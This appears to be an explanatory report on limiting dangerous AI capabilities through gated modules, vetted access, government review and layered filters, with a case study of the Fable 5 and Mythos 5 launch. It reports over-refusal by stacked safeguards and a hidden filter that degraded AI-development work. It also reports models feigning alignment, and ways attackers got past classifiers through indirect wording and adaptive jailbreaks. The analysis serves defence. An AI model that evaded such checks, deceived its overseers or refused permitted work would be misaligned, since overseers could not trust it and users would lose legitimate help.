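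Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind the ordinary ones on forbidden subjects but stayed close on permitted subjects, and GRAM followed the same trend. The evidence is weaker at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind at those sizes. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on the permitted subject, virology, was oddly high, which they attribute to their training settings.

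### A small attack on the modules

To test whether the missing knowledge was easy to restore, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages about a forbidden subject, roughly half a million tokens. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, and much better than unlearning did.

The attack used half a million tokens regardless of model size, so larger models may have resisted it better partly because it was smaller relative to their training. Half a million tokens is about 1.3% of the 800-million-parameter model's training tokens for each subject. At the same proportions, it would be 20% for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens against their filtered models, 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues say they tested a limited adversary and expect a bigger effort to recover some of the knowledge.

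The GRAM experiments used models that had only been pretrained. Turning them into assistants might weaken or strengthen the separation between modules. The scores also measure how well a model predicts text, not what it can do. GRAM is a promising way to build different products from one model, but a company couldn't yet rely on it to keep a customer from using a dangerous capability.

### Making the switch hard to bypass

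Putting a capability in a separate module does not restrict access to it if a user can persuade the system to turn the module on. Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, therefore designed a system in which the prompt cannot control access. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small modules called experts. To an existing Qwen model they added private experts trained to use software tools. A trusted record of the user's permissions determines which set of experts is available, and if the record is missing or malformed, the private set stays off.

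The researchers then tried to get around the access controls with false claims of authority, broken records, and batches that mixed permitted and forbidden users. No private expert ran in any of the 96 cases where the system should have denied access. For comparison, they put an adapter behind a simple on-off gate, and parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times when it should have been off.

The extra experts raised correct tool use from 50.7% to 72.0% in one test but made almost no difference in another. Huang and Singh stress that their method removes nothing from the original model. If the public experts can already write an exploit, locking the private ones won't prevent it. The system grants access based on the permissions record, so someone who steals an approved customer's account gets the private experts too.

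For open-weight models, the developer can't control who switches a capability on. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to lock part of a model that anyone can download. The secret key is a list of swaps between layers, affecting about 5% of the weights. The downloaded weights work as an ordinary model, and applying the swaps turns them into a more capable one.

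The two arrangements have to share most of their weights without sharing the private skill. Both first train on public text. Only the swappable weights then train on the private material, with a penalty for changing how the public version behaves. A model with 180 million parameters memorised all 400 invented facts in its private version and revealed none in its public one. A larger model learned Spanish in the same way. The method can add as little as 5% to pretraining.

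El Feghali and colleagues report that the lock resists attempts to extract the private skill by fine-tuning. But someone with enough Spanish text could still teach the public version Spanish, just as an attacker can retrain a filtered model. And if one approved user leaks the key, the developer can't change the lock on copies that people have already downloaded, a problem closed models don't have.

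### Governments as gatekeepers

So far developers have decided who gets which capabilities. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the US government to spend up to 30 days examining the most advanced models for security risks before their release. The order described participation as voluntary, and officials had not finished the framework when it first affected a major release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

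That release was GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI made the model available only to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI didn't name the customers. It had rated the model below its own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but objected to making it the long-term default. By August the model was in ordinary use.

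The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in October 2026 a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice. A licence is permission a company needs to act lawfully, and no rule required OpenAI to have one. But the government had used export controls two weeks earlier to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

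I would put less weight on the word than on the missing procedure.

A formal licence normally comes with published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Here the government examined the model and also approved individual customers, and outsiders could not see why it chose those 20. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An informal system can move faster than a licensing law, but a company that loses out has nothing definite to challenge.

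OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the main federal body for the safety of advanced models. A technical agency could publish its tests and apply the same ones to every company. OpenAI would be one of those companies, so its views on the agency's powers deserve some caution.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

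The more people a programme admits, the more likely it is that an attacker gets hold of an account. Suppose there are 5,000 approved accounts and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is:

*1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%*

If hardware keys cut the risk to one in 50,000 per account, the chance falls to about 10%. These rates are invented, but they show why account security matters so much in a large programme. The keys protect only the login, so a thief can still take over a computer that is already signed in, or copy the secret code that a company's software uses to reach the model.

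Insiders don't need to steal anything, and OpenAI may know little about the staff who get access through an approved organisation. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how security companies also build the restricted models into their own products. This benefits customers who would never apply for access themselves, but OpenAI then depends on its partners to notice abuse. A partner can reduce the risk by offering only a narrow function, such as a report on the customer's own code, instead of open conversation with the model.

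### Who is left out, and who decides

Vetting tends to favour organisations that are easy to check. A large bank has a legal department and a known address, while an independent researcher may have only a record of reporting flaws. When OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced security features, it acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

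Cost also excludes people. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and other defenders with little money. The subsidies should help organisations that qualify for access but couldn't pay for it. They do less for researchers whose country or employment makes approval difficult, and OpenAI started the programme with the United States.

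An access programme also gives the company that runs it considerable power. More than 35 products and services from OpenAI's partners include its Daybreak models, so a security company that fails the vetting may have to compete with rivals that passed. Approved users include defence organisations and law enforcement, and outsiders have to trust that they use the models only defensively. Written criteria, reasons for each rejection and an appeal to someone outside the sales and security teams would limit this power without opening the programme to everyone.

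Letting a government choose instead only transfers the power to the government. ABC News reports that Anthropic had a more contentious relationship with the administration than its rivals did, and that the Pentagon had designated it a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war. Whatever the merits of that decision, a government that is also a developer's customer and political opponent is not a neutral judge of who should have its model.

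### How long a restriction lasts

An attacker who can't get approval can use a weaker model. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says that even capable mid-tier systems give attackers a meaningful advantage (Help Net Security, *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, 2026). Vetting can therefore keep the strongest capabilities from most attackers for a while, but it can't prevent AI-assisted attacks in general.

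If the best open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the closed ones on cyber work, restricting access to a closed model gives defenders about half a year's lead. Limiting access to a few dozen organisations keeps the model safer during that time but leaves most defenders without it. Giving thousands of organisations access helps more defenders prepare but also gives attackers more accounts to steal.

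The balance depends on how quickly defenders can use the capabilities they get. OpenAI wants customers to use its $1 billion of subsidised access within six months, which is about as long as the lead lasts. A water company that waits five months for approval would have only a few weeks to find and fix flaws in its systems before attackers could download a similar model.

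## Combining safeguards and testing whether they fail together

No safeguard described so far stops everything, so developers usually combine several, which engineers call defence in depth. An attacker who gets past a model's refusals may still set off a filter, and an agent that follows a malicious instruction may still lack permission to carry it out. Combining safeguards helps less when they fail on the same inputs.

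Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once in one of every ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if the safeguards always fail together, the same rate as a single safeguard.

### The chance that two safeguards both fail

Suppose two safeguards check the same input, and harm gets through only if both miss it. They miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of harmful inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Then:

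*joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

If each safeguard misses 10%, the first part is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. With independent misses, ρ is 0 and the joint failure rate is 1%. With a ρ of 0.5, it is:

*0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%*

The second safeguard still prevents nearly half of the first one's failures, but a developer who assumed the two fail independently would expect less than a fifth of the harm that actually gets through.

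A small correlation can also be misleading when one safeguard is much better than the other. If one misses 1% of cases and the other 50%, the share that both miss can't exceed 1%, and it reaches that limit when ρ is only about 0.1. The weaker safeguard then catches nothing that the stronger one misses. Developers should therefore look at the joint failure rate as well as the correlation.

The formula covers missed attacks but not false alarms. Two filters that each flag 1% of harmless requests may flag up to 2% between them. A single filter set to flag that many might catch just as many attacks, so a fair test compares the pair with one filter that raises the same number of false alarms.

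In such a test, Anthropic's combination of a probe and a text classifier let through fewer attacks than a pair of text classifiers with the same refusal rate on harmless conversations. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe agreed less with the text classifier than the two text classifiers agreed with each other. The probe and the classifiers were trained on the same examples, so the difference probably comes from their different inputs. The researchers chose the weights for combining the scores on the test data, which may slightly exaggerate the result.

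### When filters miss the requests a model answers

A filter adds protection only on requests that the model would otherwise answer. Developers usually measure a filter's recall on all harmful requests, including those the model would refuse.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, responded to each version eight times. It gave harmful help at least once for 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

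The indirect requests could still produce harmful answers. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were worded indirectly. Two automatic graders compared those answers with the original requests and agreed that, for 297 of the 344, at least one answer was harmful.

Karne then ran seven filters on the same requests, setting each filter's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The first two columns below cover the indirect versions. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests had a version that got past the filter and that the model answered.

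| Filter | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

The filters caught requests the model refused between 1.1 and 6.4 times as often as requests it answered. Llama Guard 3 had the largest gap, and more than four fifths of the indirect requests it caught were ones the model would have refused anyway. It caught 94% of the blunt versions, so a developer who tested only those would have concluded that it worked very well.

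The last three filters in the table read the model's activations instead of the text, but that didn't solve the problem. The model's internal signal of harm was weaker for indirect requests, which helps explain both why the model answered them and why filters based on that signal missed them.

Qwen3Guard, which reads only the text, also relied on blunt wording. Karne measured the average difference between the guard's activations on blunt and indirect requests. Adding that difference to its activations on the indirect requests that Gemma had answered raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%. A difference calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so the guard had apparently learned to treat bluntness as a sign of danger.

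### Why pairing the filters barely helped

Karne next tested all 21 pairs of filters, blocking a request if either filter flagged it. With the thresholds unchanged, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single filter. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and at the same false-positive rate the best single filter missed 116.

Karne let either filter in a pair block a request and limited each pair to 1% false positives in total. No pair beat the best single filter, and the best pair missed 163 requests. Averaging the two filters' scores instead beat the best single filter for only one pair, which missed 133. All seven filters together missed 184.

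Correlated mistakes explain only part of this. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed requests together more often than independent filters would have. But even if the best pair's misses had been independent, it would still have missed about 149 requests. Each filter needed a stricter threshold to keep the pair's false positives at 1%, which removed most of the benefit of a second filter.

The filters in this experiment read only the request or the model's processing of it. A filter that also reads the answer might do better, because the answer to an indirect question can be explicit, but Karne didn't test one. The experiment also used single requests in English. The results were similar with another model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. The best text guard missed 195 of the 470 that the model answered only in a softer form.

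### Retraining a filter to ignore the wording

Retraining helped much more than adding filters. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. The model had answered 105 of those 197 in their indirect form. The table shows how the result changed with the training examples. Each time, Karne reset the threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Training examples | Caught, of answered requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
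|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, with extra harmless examples and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The guard trained only on harmful requests in all three wordings learned to treat indirect wording as dangerous. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings mostly corrected this and raised recall on answered requests from 24% to 89% overall. But the guard still flagged 9.4% of harmless requests with alarming words, far more than before retraining, and a security team would notice this immediately.

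Karne tried a common remedy for false alarms, adding harmless examples from a collection designed to measure over-refusal, but the guard's average recall on 24 other tests fell from 55% to 44%, about where it had been before retraining. The added examples were indirect requests on sensitive subjects, all labelled safe, so the guard apparently learned to classify requests in that style as safe even when they were harmful.

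### Three ways to measure shared failure

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards against an automated attacker that adapted to each one, whereas Karne's requests weren't written to defeat a particular filter. The tests used 100 harmful tasks and Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model that is fairly easy to jailbreak.

Two of the safeguards looked for unusual text, one was a guard model and two were probes. Another added an instruction that encouraged the model to refuse. The last answered several slightly altered copies of each prompt and took a vote. The experiment measured three quantities that are easy to confuse:

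| Quantity | What the researchers compared | What it tells a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Separate attacks, each adapted to one safeguard | Whether an attacker can get help with the same tasks past each safeguard |
| Shared failure on one prompt | Both safeguards' results on exactly the same prompt | Whether one safeguard catches what the other misses |
| Failure of the assembled system | An attack on all the safeguards working together | How often an attacker succeeds against the real product |

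The correlation in the formula should be based on how often both safeguards fail on the same prompt. Two safeguards can both be vulnerable on the same task even though each would block the prompt that gets past the other.

The study's best-known number, 0.620, is the average correlation between two runs of attacks on a model with no safeguard in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attacks three times and compared which tasks succeeded in each run. The results were correlated mainly because some tasks are easier than others. The number is a baseline for shared vulnerability, because two safeguards that do nothing would show about this much correlation. It does not measure whether working safeguards fail together.

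Putting 0.620 into the formula can give an impossible answer. The guard model let through 3% of attacks and the voting method 65%, so:

*0.03 × 0.65 + 0.620 × √(0.03 × 0.97 × 0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 0.07*

This would mean that both safeguards fail on 7% of attacks, although the guard model fails on only 3%.

Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations for separate attacks ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest was only 0.026 above the baseline, which varied from 0.564 to 0.658 between pairs of runs. The safeguards tended to fail on the same tasks, but the experiment couldn't show that this came from similarities between the safeguards.

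Developers also need to compare the results for shared prompts with those of the unprotected model. Two of the safeguards had a correlation of 1.000 on 800 attack prompts because neither blocked any of them. Four of the seven almost always passed the model's own answer through unchanged. Without the comparison, a developer might conclude that these safeguards shared a blind spot, when they were hardly doing anything.

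### What happened when the safeguards ran together

Most of the protection came from the guard model, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six safeguards without it. They counted the tasks on which all six had failed when attacked separately, and from this predicted that 47% of attacks on the combination would succeed. When they attacked the combination, 57% succeeded. Attacks on the strongest of the six alone succeeded 65% of the time, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as expected.

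Part of that gap probably comes from chance, because an attack may fail in one run and succeed in the next. Counting only the tasks where attacks succeeded in all six separate runs would make the prediction too low even if the safeguards did nothing. The researchers also attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. In either case, combining the separate test results would have made the system look safer than it was.

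The assembled system also refused honest users more often than expected from the separate tests. For 60 of 100 harmless prompts, at least one of the seven safeguards led to a refusal when tested alone. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that none of the safeguards had refused alone. The unprotected model refused 8. On a second collection of harmless prompts, chosen because models often refuse them, the assembled system refused 398 of 400.

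All seven safeguards together let through about 2% of attacks, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. The other six added very little protection against this attacker and caused many more refusals.

The guard model's score also depended on the attack. A second automated attack, which used a different method and about a thirtieth as many prompts, got past the guard model 19% of the time, though it did much worse than the first attack against the other safeguards. A developer who tested with only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the guard model, the one safeguard that seemed to work.

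These are old, small models, and the exact rates don't apply to current products. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment with Llama-2, which refuses more readily, all 300 attacks on the full set of safeguards failed. But the system also refused every harmless prompt in both collections, which made it useless and was the main reason it was safe.

### Rules and model judges for agents

Combining safeguards worked better when they used very different methods. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested gates that check an agent's actions before it carries them out, using 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One gate was a set of 174 fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text. The others were language models acting as judges.

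Two Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Independent judges would have missed 1.1% together, but these missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. Rearranging the formula gives the correlation:

*ρ = (0.052 − 0.105²) / (0.105 × 0.895) ≈ 0.43*

On their own, the rules were slightly worse than either judge, missing 13.4%. But the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, or seven actions, which is about what we would expect if their misses were independent. Using judges from different companies didn't have the same benefit. A DeepSeek judge's misses were about as strongly correlated with the Claude judges' misses as the Claude judges' misses were with each other.

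A safeguard's individual score was a poor guide to what it added to a combination. When Yang gave the rule gate extra rules for cloud services, the gate's miss rate fell by a fifth. But the new rules caught nothing that any team of three judges had missed, because the judges already recognised those actions.

Rules also work only where someone has anticipated the danger. The original rules missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions from cloud computing and other areas they did not target. On another research team's collection, every gate missed most of the dangerous actions, and pairing rules with a judge gave only about half the benefit expected if the two failed independently.

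Nobody tried to defeat the gates in these tests. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them and then concentrate on fooling the judge. Yang also stresses that the lack of a clear correlation doesn't prove independence, because the rules and judges missed so few actions together. Even so, an organisation that already has one model judge would probably gain more from good rules than from a second judge.

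### Shared weaknesses in alignment training

The experiments so far concern harmful requests or actions, whatever the model's aims. There is much less to measure for misalignment, because developers don't have many models known to be secretly working against them. Dung and Mai instead compared seven alignment methods by asking which conditions would make each one fail.

They judged that three relatively cheap methods share most of their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. All three could fail if a model learns early on to pretend to share its developers' aims, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. Using all three may therefore add less protection than using three methods with different weaknesses.

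Debate and representation engineering looked more complementary. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the systems collude. Representation engineering changes a model's activations directly, so collusion is not a problem, but a deceptive model might evade it. Both still depend on training or adjustments working as intended in new situations. Dung and Mai based these judgements on reasoning rather than tests, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

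The paper's comparison leaves out monitoring and other controls outside the model, but describes them as promising additions because they work so differently from the methods it compares. A permission that stops an agent from reaching a server doesn't depend on the agent's aims. But one mistake can still weaken both external controls and safeguards within the model. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, an error left the models online although they had been told they were offline, which probably made them more willing to treat real targets as simulated.

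### A procedure for testing a combination

A developer or customer can test a combination in seven steps:

1. **Decide what counts as a failure.** For a chatbot this might be a usable harmful answer, and for an agent a forbidden action that it carries out. The tester also has to decide how to count requests that a safeguard sends to a person. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. They should count as caught only if someone will review them before the agent acts.

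2. **Find out what the model does without the other safeguards.** The tester runs each harmful request several times, in several wordings, and records which ones the model answers. This also reveals problems that a filter would hide, such as the lost refusals that SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

3. **Run each safeguard on the same inputs.** The most useful score is recall on the requests the model answered. For each pair, the tester counts the inputs that both missed and compares the result with *p₁p₂*. A safeguard that catches few of the others' misses may not be worth its cost.

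4. **Compare options at the same false-positive rate.** The total should cover the whole combination. If one filter with a looser threshold does as well as two, the second filter only adds expense.

5. **Attack the assembled system.** The attackers should know which safeguards they face and use more than one kind of attack. Repeating each attack shows how much of the result is luck. For an agent, the tester should also give it honest tasks that it can finish only by breaking a rule, since a misaligned action needs no malicious user.

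6. **Count the assembled system's false refusals.** The harmless tests should include ordinary requests, expert work and questions that merely sound dangerous, with a separate total for each group.

7. **Repeat the tests after every change.** A new model, filter, threshold or standing instruction can change how the safeguards work together. So can a change that nobody announces. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 handled 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was the model name recorded with each answer. The tester should therefore record the model's version on every call.

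The number of tests limits how confident we can be in the result. Yang's seven joint misses in 560 actions are consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%. If a system has no failures in *n* independent tests, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the result would apply only to attacks like the ones tested.

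## One model released in two versions: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic used a combination of safeguards to launch a model that it considered too dangerous to release without them. It sold the model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to anyone and came with new classifiers for sensitive subjects. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that secure critical software.

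Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had kept its first Mythos model from the public because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that it had still not developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

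### Where a flagged request goes

When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the user saw a notice and got an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The classifiers covered three areas. In cybersecurity, they flagged requests for exploits and for other stages of an attack, such as spreading from one computer to the next. In biology and chemistry, they flagged most requests. They also flagged attempts at distillation, in which rivals collect Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models.

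Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the block because it worried about well-resourced groups and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

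In Anthropic's offensive security tests, Fable 5 scored zero when the system blocked flagged requests outright. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* reports that Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time on one of those tests, which involved flaws in the Firefox browser. However, nobody tried to evade the classifiers in these tests, and most customers get the fallback instead of a block. Anthropic says Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on security tasks with the fallback on.

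The older model therefore needs testing as carefully as the new one. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software developer paddo (2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests on the later version 5.1 ran on the fallback model. These attacks are less worrying than a successful attack on Fable itself, but they still worked against Anthropic's product.

At first Anthropic also had a hidden safeguard that made Fable 5 less effective when a request seemed to be about developing advanced AI models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic soon apologised and replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback, warning that this would mean more false positives. An attacker who sees every block can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so a visible filter has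 to block a wider range of requests. But customers who don't know about a filter can't appeal against it or switch to another product because of it.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that many jailbreaks unblock only one specific behaviour. If the margin is large, that behaviour is likely to be a harmless one the classifier had blocked as a precaution.

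After the launch, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
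| Benign | Debugging, installing updates, analysing logs, responding to break-ins | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The engineer who wanted a working exploit for the React flaw would fall into the second category, even if the company owned the server. Anthropic accepts that such work is part of security professionals' daily work, but planned to block these requests until it could better identify legitimate users.

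Some early users found the filters broader than this list implies. According to longform.social, Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, found that Fable 5 passed routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use. One person's early tests can't show how often this happened, but Anthropic tells customers to expect high fallback rates in security work.

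Anthropic's headline figure was that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many messages, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic's earlier weapons filter flagged. Suppose a session has 20 messages, each equally likely to trigger a classifier independently of the others. A 5% rate per session would then mean:

*rate per message = 1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.26%*

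That is about five times the rate of the earlier filter, which covered far fewer subjects. Flags probably cluster in a few sessions about security or biology, and most other customers never see one.

### How hard people tried to break it

Before the release, outsiders paid by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for jailbreaks without finding a universal one. Other organisations also failed to find a universal jailbreak for long agent tasks, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none.

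These results are encouraging but don't rule out a universal jailbreak. The public test of Anthropic's 2025 weapons filter found one within a week, although an earlier, longer contest on a stricter prototype had found none. The institute's progress in a short test is also concerning, because criminals who expect to make money from an attack can work for months.

Anthropic expected people to find ways around the safeguards eventually, and wanted to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough for its staff to notice first. Because an attacker can split a harmful project into many requests that each look innocent, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who reached the models through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looked at it. Even so, a bank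 or hospital may have good reasons, or legal duties, not to leave its data with a supplier for a month.

Soon after the launch, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only gotten past the model's own refusals, and that the separate classifiers remained in place. That distinction is sensible when judging whether someone can get help with a serious attack, but getting past the refusals still removes one of the layers Anthropic was counting on.

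### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the vetted defenders using Mythos 5.

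The government cited national security, but its letter did not explain the specific concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic later said the cause was a report from Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

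Officials had some reason to be cautious. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model, and Fable 5 differed only in its safeguards. If someone had found a way past those safeguards, the government might have had little time to determine the extent of the bypass. Suspending a model for a few days is much easier to reverse than a successful attack on a power company.

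Anthropic replied that the bypass had not given access to any of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over such narrow findings would stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses.

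If those comparisons are right, the Amazon report alone was a weak reason to withdraw the model. But Anthropic ran the comparisons itself and had an interest in restoring the model. A bypass that produced something harmless might also work for more dangerous requests, so the government needed to know how widely it worked as well as what it had produced.

Export controls also suited the problem poorly, because the order applied only to foreigners and an American criminal with the same jailbreak would have been just as dangerous. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. A company can't easily show that it has fixed a failure if it doesn't know which failure worried the government.

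Because Anthropic had kept the weights, it could within hours withdraw a product used around the world. That control also made every customer dependent on one company and one government.

### Returning with a stricter filter

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

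The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the change slightly improved a system that was already good, but interrupted programmers more often.

The fallback makes the new classifier's benefit harder to judge. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just named among the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped the request, a user could get much the same answer. The new classifier would matter more if a variation of the bypass could reach abilities that only Fable had. The 99% block rate applies to a known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles such variations.

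### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute showed that companies and governments had no shared way to judge a jailbreak. Software security has one for ordinary flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting something similar for jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity. It scores four things:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
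|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster |
| Breadth | Works on one narrow target | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist knowledge to find | Already public |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the grading stops at CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the final level, for example when several jailbreaks work together, but can't lower it.

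Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably also score zero under the draft, because weaker models could do the same things. That score would have supported Anthropic's side of the dispute that led to the draft. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is reasonable, since an attacker gains little from breaking into a model to get what another one offers freely. But as open-weight models improve, the same jailbreak will receive lower grades, even if attacks using all these models are becoming more common. A government may need to measure that total danger separately.

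Independent graders would make the scale more useful. A developer has a reason to rate a jailbreak of its own product as minor, while a competitor or an attention-seeking researcher may have a reason to rate it as severe.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Over the next five months, Anthropic gradually narrowed the filters and widened vetted access.

| Date (2026) | Change for everyone | Change for vetted users |
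|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches, with most biology and offensive security work going to Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 opens to Glasswing partners |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | Mythos 5 is back for some US organisations |
| 7 August | Biology fallbacks drop by about 85% | |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 may look for software flaws but not write exploits, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions | Mythos 5.1 opens to the first vetted life scientists |
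| 6 October | | Security teams can apply for three levels of access |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 makes about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 is available through both access programmes |

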